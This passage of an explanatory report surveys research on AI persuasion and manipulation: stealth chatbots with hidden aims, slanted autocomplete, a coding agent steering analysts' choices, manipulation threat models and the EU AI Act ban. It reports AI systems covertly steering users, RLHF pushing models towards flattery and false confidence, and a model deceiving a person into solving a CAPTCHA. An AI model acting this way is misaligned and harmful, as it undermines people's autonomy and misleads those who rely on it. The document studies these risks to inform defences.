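The chatbot's main difficulty was that few conversations gave it a chance to bring up UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which helped raise the share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Most political topics would offer fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the service, compared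 with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

The shortage of openings doesn't fully explain the result. Among people who answered the final survey, the stealth instruction raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it influenced only those people, the average effect on them was about:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' own estimate is 0.068 SD (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136), still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift further. The most likely reason is that a passing remark makes a weak case. Sentences naming UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one, and persuasion tends to rise with claim density.

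Timing also favoured the overt conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many people in the stealth group had read their last argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who'd had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it covers people selected by their own behaviour, but the result is consistent with an effect that fades quickly. They dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey because the stealth effect was small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

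The experiment also can't show that hiding an aim weakens persuasion, because the two treatments differed in length and focus as well. An earlier pilot on the same service suggests that a hidden aim can work reasonably well when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. After about nine weeks, the difference was 0.03 SD, which could easily be chance.

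The pilot was not preregistered, but it resembles a more plausible threat than a chatbot that keeps steering conversations towards UBI. People already ask assistants about medicines, investments and ballot measures, so a company that wanted to mislead them could do so in its assistant's answers, without having to bring up the topic.

A determined company might also persuade more people than the stealth instruction did. The researchers used an optimiser to refine the instruction's wording, but it targeted how often and how naturally the chatbot raised UBI, not how many people changed their minds. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them warier than ordinary users. But few Americans have firm views on UBI, so a hidden campaign on a more familiar issue would probably have even less effect.

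Some participants did notice something. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot throughout, the stealth group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the two groups trusted the chatbot about equally and sent about the same number of messages.

Noticing the aim may not protect people much. The overt chatbot was far more obvious, yet it moved opinions about ten times as far. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. People may also be satisfied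 with an adviser that works against them. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the experiment with a hidden-aim adviser, at least three quarters of the people it had misled or tried to mislead called it helpful.

### An effect that writers did not notice

A writing assistant comments on whatever the person is already writing about, so it doesn't need to bring up the topic itself. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large experiment on whether such an assistant can change people's views. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour social media for half of this group and criticise it for the other half. Writers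 could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side in their posts. Laziness explains some of this, since the fastest writers leaned furthest towards the assistant's position. But people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and their own opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 SD in the other direction.

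Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 percent of those who probably agreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who probably disagreed. Those who probably disagreed were also less likely to say that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument (about 20 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who probably agreed).

Some people seem to have misremembered what they used to think. The researchers waited until after the task to ask people what they had believed before it, because stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. The answers leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.14 SD, although the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' real starting opinions should have been about the same. Someone who misremembers their old opinion like this will have trouble noticing that it has changed.

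The experiment covered one topic, one session and one old model. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up, covered more topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and whether people with serious criminal convictions should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

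Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people did not realise that the suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an aggregator's summary, reports an average shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That is about as far as the overt conversation moved people on UBI. Both shifts were measured soon after the task, so they do not show how long the change lasts.

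Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reliably reduced the shift in their opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of pop-up messages on 669 writers. Some of the messages warned writers that AI tends to make their political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw these warnings edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than those who saw no warning, and they were just as likely to prefer the AI's version to their own.

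One possible reason is that a general warning doesn't identify what to correct. A person who reads that the assistant may be biased still has to work out which suggestions are misleading and which good arguments are missing. If the assistant has just reminded them that social media can spread bullying, that is still a good reason to worry about social media. The problem is that the assistant left out the arguments on the other side, and a warning doesn't supply them.

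### Reasons whose source people did not mention

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make the important decisions when they give work to an AI agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested that assumption in a trial with 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for about an hour on data from an invented farming cooperative that wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for its farms.

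The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. Each had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Another coin flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that the agent's hidden instructions required it to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

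A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no influence. Across the four analytical decisions, they agreed with it 86 percent of the time. This means they were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

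The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the option it preferred, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. So the agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly by shaping the estimate that analysts based it on. This analysis was exploratory, but the explanation is plausible because an analyst who distrusts the agent's conclusion may still trust a number they believe they worked out themselves.

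A sample of 50 is large enough to establish a 72-point effect but too small to measure the effect on the recommendation precisely or to show who is most resistant. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, but a trial this small could have missed quite a large difference. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and tested one agent on one task for a fictional client.

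Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This is weaker evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence than it may seem, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally explain why it is suitable, not who suggested it. A better test would show analysts each argument and ask where they first came across it. Those who felt that the recommendation was their own were partly right, since the agent's direct advice about it had little clear effect, but they probably missed how much the agent had influenced the analysis behind it.

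People overlook such influences even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

The analysts also had good reason to listen to the agent. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI and 55 percent of those done without it. The comparison is rough, because the researchers randomised the agent's preferences and not whether people used it. Still, accepting a competent agent's view on a question with two reasonable answers is not obviously a mistake. The danger is greater when thousands of analysts accept the same agent's view, because their agreement will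 look like independent confirmation.

### Do these results need automatic association?

Argument, deference and self-persuasion can explain all of these results, though the experiments don't show how much each one contributed.

The social media pilot gives the clearest sign that arguments persuaded people. The slanted chatbot reduced people's agreement that scientists consider social media harmful. The drop was 0.19 SD at first and about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Agreement that social media helps people stay connected to friends and family hardly changed. If the chatbot had simply given social media more pleasant associations, both answers should have shifted. Many people may already have agreed with the second statement, leaving less room for an increase, but the pattern looks more like people learning a one-sided account of the evidence.

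The agent gave the analysts both a preference and its reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the reasons persuaded them or they just went along with the preference. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open. A future trial could test this by having the agent give some analysts only the preference and others only the reasons. Either explanation would require the analysts to understand what the agent had written. A technical argument for comparing farms before and after they joined a programme also has few emotional associations to exploit.

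The writing experiments are the hardest to explain. Jakesch and colleagues thought that the assistant's influence was "at least partly subconscious" because few people noticed its slant, and because people's posts leaned towards its side from the first sentence, whereas new information should have changed their views gradually. Neither reason is strong evidence of an unconscious process. The assistant can suggest an argument while someone is still writing the first sentence, and that argument can affect what they write. People can also consciously weigh every argument they read without noticing that all of them come from one side.

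New arguments are probably not the whole explanation, however. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that suggestions made during writing changed people's opinions more than reading similar information did. One possible explanation is self-persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues cite self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm views infer what they think from what they have just said or done. For example, someone who has written three sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it.

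That can't easily explain a shift in people who accepted none of the suggestions, unless the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might happen. The suggestions drew writers' attention as they were forming an idea and influenced which ideas seemed natural to pursue next. When writers reworded a suggestion, they worked its framing into their own experiences and reasoning. The study was not designed to establish causes, but the process it describes requires only that people read the suggestions and think about them.

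Associations could still have contributed. A suggestion that mentions social media alongside "community" or "bullying" pairs it with something pleasant or unpleasant, as in evaluative conditioning. The effects that Jakesch and colleagues found were also smaller than the average effect in conditioning experiments. To test this, researchers could give some writers suggestions full of pleasant words irrelevant to the question, and give others relevant arguments in neutral language. If associations matter much, the pleasant suggestions should shift opinions too.

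## What should a threat model of AI manipulation assume?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and how the harm would happen. Developers use it to decide what to test and which defences to build. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capability it would need to follow them.

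The threat a developer assumes affects what they check. A developer worried about subliminal flashes would inspect video frames, while one worried about hidden aims would check an assistant's instructions. The evidence so far favours concentrating on trusted advisers that have hidden aims and use visible arguments. The threat model should also include involuntary associations, but as a smaller danger that developers have barely tested.

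### Two accounts of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

A system has an incentive to change something about a person if the change would raise its reward in training. Suppose a shop's system chooses which pictures to show shoppers and earns reward for each click. If the pictures can affect a shopper's mood, and the mood can affect what they click on, the system has an incentive to influence moods. It may never learn to do so, perhaps because it has too little data.

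Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. It is unclear whether this covers an optimiser that tries thousands of headlines and keeps the best one, since it reliably finds what works but may never predict how anyone will respond. A definition of manipulation that requires intent could therefore miss the procedure most likely to find a strange but effective stimulus.

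Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Automatic associations don't fit this scheme well. In Gawronski's conditioning experiment, people knew about the pairings and tried to resist them, but their feelings still shifted. The scheme would classify this as coercion because they hadn't assented, yet nobody had coerced them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, though it accepts that covertness is often a good proxy.

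Carroll and colleagues discuss an account of harm in which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. By this measure, a sunny photograph that leads someone to choose one of two equally good teas does no harm. Carroll and colleagues also point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may give people no new information, yet are not clearly manipulative.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They count that damage as a harm even if the person ends up making a good choice. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

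The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. Pairing something with a pleasant stimulus bypasses reason if it changes someone's taste without their noticing. A photograph of cake counters reason when a dieter feels a craving and knows it conflicts with their judgment. Under this distinction, exploiting automatic associations can therefore count as manipulation whether or not people notice them.

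However, association is not among the six groups of mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues list. The last column of the table suggests where it could play a part.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of harm, as rated by El-Sayed and colleagues | Possible role for association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Fake expertise, false identity | Higher | Little, because it works through false beliefs |
| Manipulative strategies | Fear, guilt, threats | Higher | Frightening words and pictures |
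| Seeming human | A name, a voice, a face | Intermediate | A voice that brings someone else to mind |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring | Intermediate | Pleasant chats that make the system better liked |
| Altering the choice | Defaults, framing, leaving out facts | Intermediate | "Saved" and "die" in the disease problem |
| Personalisation | Adapting to views or personality | Lower | Finding one person's private associations |

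The ratings reflect how far each mechanism undermines a person's autonomy, not how well it works. Personalisation is rated lowest because tailoring an honest argument to someone does not in itself wrong them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. That fits the experiments with advisers who had hidden aims very well. It would probably exclude a shop that uses attractive colours, because customers already know that the shop wants to sell them something.

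### Do more manipulative tactics have more effect?

A developer could estimate the danger of manipulation by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts if those tactics reliably worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this idea with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented food supplements.

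A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear, false urgency and turning people against an out-group. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies from the model with the list of tactics contained at least one listed tactic, compared with 8.8 percent from the other version. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The version with the list did better on one of the four outcomes in the investment task and on at least one in the supplement task. These results broadly agree with those of Sabour and colleagues, who found no clear benefit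 from adding tactics to a hidden aim.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

A threat model should rely on measured effects rather than counts of tactics, especially for associations, because none of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted involves pairing an option with something pleasant. If a model learned to do that, their count would not include it, but a comparison of people's choices might reveal the effect.

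### The dispute over AI negotiators

In 2026, Smolinski and colleagues published ethical guidelines for AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf. According to an August 2026 post on Schimmack's Replication Index blog, they warned that such agents could exploit "unconscious priming far more precisely" than humans can. Schimmack objected that they had cited the 1996 walking-speed study without mentioning its later failure to replicate.

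Schimmack thinks the ethical concern is legitimate but focuses on the wrong danger. He expects AI to become exceptionally good at personalised persuasion that people can see. His example is a brand that convinces people it is cool. A buyer can understand that message and still knowingly pay more for the product because they value the image.

He is right about the evidence for priming. Independent replications of behavioural priming found an average effect of zero, and greater precision doesn't help an agent if there is no effect to exploit. A defender of the guidelines could reply that the average may hide opposite effects in different people, which an agent that knew them well could use. But the agent would need thousands of choices from one person to learn how that person reacts, and most people negotiate over a house or a salary only a few times in their lives.

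Schimmack's alternative also needs some correction. In the largest tests, personal data has added less than half a point out of 100 to AI's persuasive effect, so there is little reason yet to put personalisation at the centre of the threat. Persuasion can also be covert even when people can see it. The 50 data analysts could read everything their coding agent wrote, but few mentioned it when they explained their choices.

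In a negotiation, a person's own assistant may be a greater danger than the other side's agent. People expect the other side's agent to favour its client, so they have a reason to be wary of its claims, but they have much less reason to doubt an assistant that is supposed to be helping them. A single sentence from that assistant, such as "this is about as low as they will go", could cost them thousands of pounds.

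### What the evidence leaves open

People who still worry about involuntary responses can reasonably argue that researchers have hardly tested the most dangerous stimuli, those that an optimiser with a good proxy for human responses might find. Better vision models have already produced much stronger effects on what people see, and Akbulut and colleagues leave personalised subliminal techniques to future work.

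Optimisers have produced modest gains through ordinary changes when researchers used them for something close to real persuasion, as with AdLlama and the hotel photographs. The algorithm that had a very large effect on people's choices in a game controlled the rewards. These results make a powerful undiscovered stimulus less likely, but they can't rule out one that looks unnatural, because the searches mostly stayed within natural-looking text and pictures. Developers could look for a powerful stimulus by having an optimiser choose among replies that make the same claims in different words, then testing the winning replies on new people.

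Long exposure is another concern. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that an AI system could persuade someone over many conversations, in steps too small to notice. Carroll and colleagues add that a system rewarded over a long period has more opportunities to manipulate. A video service might make someone addicted through a thousand recommendations, though it can't with just one. A companion app may talk to a lonely person every evening, and a headset could control much of what its wearer sees.

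The experiments on repetition are somewhat reassuring. The effects of conditioning and mere exposure mostly level off within about 20 encounters, and the effect of a stealth chatbot's occasional remarks showed no sign of building up over eight weeks. A headset could show someone the same pairing hundreds of times, but most of those repetitions would probably add little.

These findings are a poor guide to emotional dependence, because the stealth experiment used a general assistant that people trusted only moderately. Someone who relies on an AI companion for comfort might follow its advice to please it or to avoid losing it. Dependence also differs from an unnoticed association, because people can usually tell that they are attached to a companion, even if they don't know how its maker profits from the attachment.

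Finally, average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the factors that affect how easily someone is persuaded. They mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that persuasion attempts that seem to fail in tests may still influence vulnerable people the testers did not consider.

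This is the most serious of these concerns, and existing experiments can't settle it because researchers can't ethically try to cause such harm. A threat model should therefore allow for the possibility that some people may be much easier to influence than the average volunteer. It doesn't need to assume that the influence works through hidden associations. In the Belgian case, the reported danger came from what the chatbot told the man, and a developer can look for such messages in transcripts.

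### A hundred thousand votes

Even a tiny average effect could matter if it reached enough people. Suppose 10 million people who oppose universal basic income use a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue for it before a referendum. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, stealth persuasion raised the share of people taking the chatbot's side by about one percentage point:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 votes

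The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result could range from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000.

One overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, compared with 0.034 SD for the stealth chatbot. The share of users who would need an overt conversation to produce the same average shift is:

0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9 percent, or a little over 900,000 people. The overt conversation moved the share of people taking the chatbot's side by 21 points, so using that measure instead gives about 5 percent.

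The calculation generously assumes that survey answers translate into votes, that everyone votes, that ordinary users would talk to the chatbot as often as the paid volunteers did, and that the effects would last until polling day. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, so a campaign would have to hold its conversations very close to the vote to match it.

The assumption that all 10 million users start out opposed is especially important. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, but a real campaign would push everyone in the same direction. If half the users already supported basic income, only 5 million would be left to convert, and the gain would fall to about 50,000 votes.

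An overt campaign would also have to get people to talk to it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If those costs held at scale, persuading 100,000 voters would cost about $5 million to $7.5 million with AI and $10 million without it.

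Stealth would appeal to a company that runs a popular assistant mainly because the company already has its users' attention. But secretly slanting the assistant's remarks would leave a lot of evidence. If 10 million users each had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, they would have 800 million conversations in total. If the chatbot brought up basic income as often as it did in the experiment, about 27 million of those conversations would contain the slanted remarks. Journalists could compare the answers different users received, and an employee could leak the instruction. The company might still take the risk in a close referendum, so a threat model should include this possibility.

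### From the laboratory to real life

Most experiments on AI persuasion probably exaggerate its immediate effect in everyday life. Researchers pay people to read the messages, whereas a campaign, as Simon notes, has to compete for attention. Researchers also usually measure opinions within minutes and rarely let an opponent reply.

Experiments may also underestimate the danger in some situations, because volunteers know they are in a study, have no long relationship with the system and face little real loss. Akbulut and colleagues did let people give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement, but the charities, funds and supplements were invented.

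The comparison group can also change how effective the AI appears. The AI seemed least effective in the supplement task, but the comparison group in that task had read what they thought were focus group reviews, which were unusually persuasive. The AI's advantage over those reviews was therefore smaller than its advantage over no message would have been.

Results from one country may not apply in another. People in India responded differently from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, though the direction of the difference varied. King (2026) acknowledges in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. A developer could predict real-world behaviour better by running field trials on harmless topics through the assistants people ordinarily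 use, and measuring their opinions again weeks later.

### What different persuaders would do

Advertisers have the best reasons to use associations. They sell to large numbers of people, see quickly whether a change raises sales and lose little when a test fails. An advertiser with a new drink could show it with pleasant pictures, repeat its name and let an optimiser choose the lighting. The advertiser would have no reason to hide the pictures, since conditioning seems to work better when people notice the pairing. For an expensive product such as a car, it would do better to add an assistant that answers questions but leaves out unfavourable facts.

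Outsiders may struggle to check what an advertiser does. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that a company using personalised advertising may create so many versions of its ads that even the company can't monitor them or recover them later.

A political operator gets much less feedback, because elections are rare and votes are secret. Voters also hear from the other side and often have settled preferences. The operator would therefore do best with an AI that makes many relevant claims to undecided people, whether or not those claims are true. Emotional pictures, or a portrait of the candidate blended with the voter's face, might help an unknown candidate. Subliminal messages would add the risk of a scandal for little or no expected gain.

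An AI system might also influence people in order to gain their approval or help. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a proxy learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the model towards answers that the proxy scores highly. Carroll and colleagues argue that this gives the model an incentive to win approval by any means, including an authoritative tone that makes wrong answers look right. They also mention emojis that appeal to people's emotions.

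Training of this kind could plausibly teach a model associative tricks without anyone intending it. The raters make a huge number of quick judgments and have little at stake, so slightly more pleasant wording could raise a score slightly. But flattery and false confidence also raise scores, probably by more. Developers could check for all of these by testing whether a model's ratings have risen faster than the accuracy and usefulness of its answers.

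A deployed system with a specific goal, such as obtaining a password, would usually have only a few people to ask and no chance to test thousands of messages on them. A believable reason for the request would be much more useful than trial and error. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an early case in which a language model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a visually impaired human. A system that people already rely on might not need to lie, because it could recommend the option that serves its goal and give a respectable argument for it.

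### What developers watch for

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It left the problem to other measures, including its rules against using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

The April 2026 version keeps that threshold but calls it exploratory. A model would reach the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations while interacting with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The wording does not specify a method of persuasion, so a powerful associative technique would count as much as a powerful argument.

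The threshold is less suited to other threats. It concerns people who talk to the model, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that produces millions of advertisements. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. A model that manipulates people for its own ends would fall under the framework's provisions on misalignment. The 2026 version added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, though none for manipulation. A stealth campaign that shifted a local referendum might therefore fall short of the only manipulation threshold.

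Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest security for the weights of a model that reaches the threshold. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. This reasoning seems sensible for a campaign lasting months, but less so for false claims spread the night before an election.

The human tests that Akbulut and colleagues describe, which the company used to assess Gemini 3 Pro, covered only text. In March 2026, King wrote that research on audio, video, images and AI agents would come next. The most useful study would give different people the same claims as plain text, in a warm voice or alongside emotional pictures, and compare their choices. Any difference would come from the voice or the pictures, an effect that text-only tests can't measure.

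## Do laws on covert persuasion target what works?

Google DeepMind chose its own threshold for harmful manipulation, but the law also sets one for any company that offers an AI system in the European Union. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. The ban first lists subliminal techniques, which have the weakest evidence that they work. It also covers some kinds of influence that work much better, such as advice from an assistant with a hidden aim, but only if serious harm is likely. Broadcasting and consumer laws have no such condition, so they deal with some cases better.

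### What the AI Act bans

The ban applies to companies that supply an AI system and to those that use one. A system breaks it only if all of these are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
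- That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads each condition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission wants regulators to read the ban narrowly, because a breach carries the Act's highest fines.

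### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The Act doesn't define "subliminal techniques". The Commission gives examples, including images flashed too quickly to register, words masked by other sounds, faint physical sensations and pictures hidden inside other pictures. It also lists misdirection, which draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another, and tricks that alter a user's sense of time. It warns of brain-computer interfaces and "dream-hacking" as well.

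Most of these examples involve something people can't perceive. But the Commission also describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their decisions. By that description, even a stimulus in plain view could be subliminal. The position of the stockings would qualify, since shoppers had no idea it affected their judgment. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, guidance on the ban from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), uses the ordinary, narrower meaning, which covers only stimuli that people don't consciously see or hear.

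The disagreement matters less than it would have under the first draft of the Act, which covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Its examples are background sounds or images that make users anxious, and messages tailored to someone's personal data, when either leads to significant harm. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A system might learn it from its training data, or because people rated manipulative answers more highly. An optimiser that found a manipulative picture by trial and error could therefore break the law even if nobody understood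 why the picture worked. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors will not usually count as deceptive if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

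The Commission says the ban can still apply when people are aware of an attempt to influence them, if they can't control or resist its effect. This is sensible, because people who tried to suppress a conditioned liking only partly succeeded.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives accurate information, is open about the system's objectives and leaves people free to decide. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. Consent can also make a technique acceptable, so a language course could use subliminal messages if its users freely agreed to them. The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that lawfully uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Such a chatbot might not help much, since subliminal self-help tapes have a poor record.

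### How much distortion, and how much harm?

The Act's wording on distortion comes from EU consumer law. The European Commission interprets distortion as a substantial effect on someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. Regulators can act before the effect occurs, but they need enough evidence that it is likely or that the system could cause it. They must consider existing scientific knowledge.

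They will usually ask how an average member of the target group would respond, but can consider particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. The consumer-law test the Commission draws on is not statistical, so no set percentage of people has to change their decision.

This makes experimental results awkward to apply. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people facing emotional decisions were about three times as likely to switch to a harmful option when their adviser had a hidden aim as when it was helpful. Most still did not switch, but a regulator could reasonably find that the adviser had impaired their decisions, because it was working against them while they relied on it for an honest comparison. The same finding would be much harder to justify for the stealth chatbot that shifted the views of about one person in a hundred on universal basic income.

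The harm condition probably excludes more cases than any other. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, significant harms include sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will not normally count as significant harm.

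The guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". Suppose a shop with 10 million visitors uses manipulative pictures to make one visitor in 50 spend an extra €20:

10,000,000 × 1/50 × €20 = €4,000,000

The shop gains €4 million, but nobody loses more than €20. The number of victims helps determine whether the harm is significant, but on the Commission's reading, a large number of victims can't make trivial individual losses significant.

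A secretly slanted assistant might change 100,000 votes in a national referendum without harming any voter's health or finances. The Commission accepts that harm to society can add to individual harm in some cases, but it doesn't clearly treat a distorted vote alone as enough for the ban on manipulation to apply. The ban might therefore not cover a campaign that changed the referendum's result. A separate EU regulation on political advertising would be more likely to cover it, because that regulation requires advertisements to be labelled and restricts targeting with personal data.

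### Fines, amendments and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €7 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

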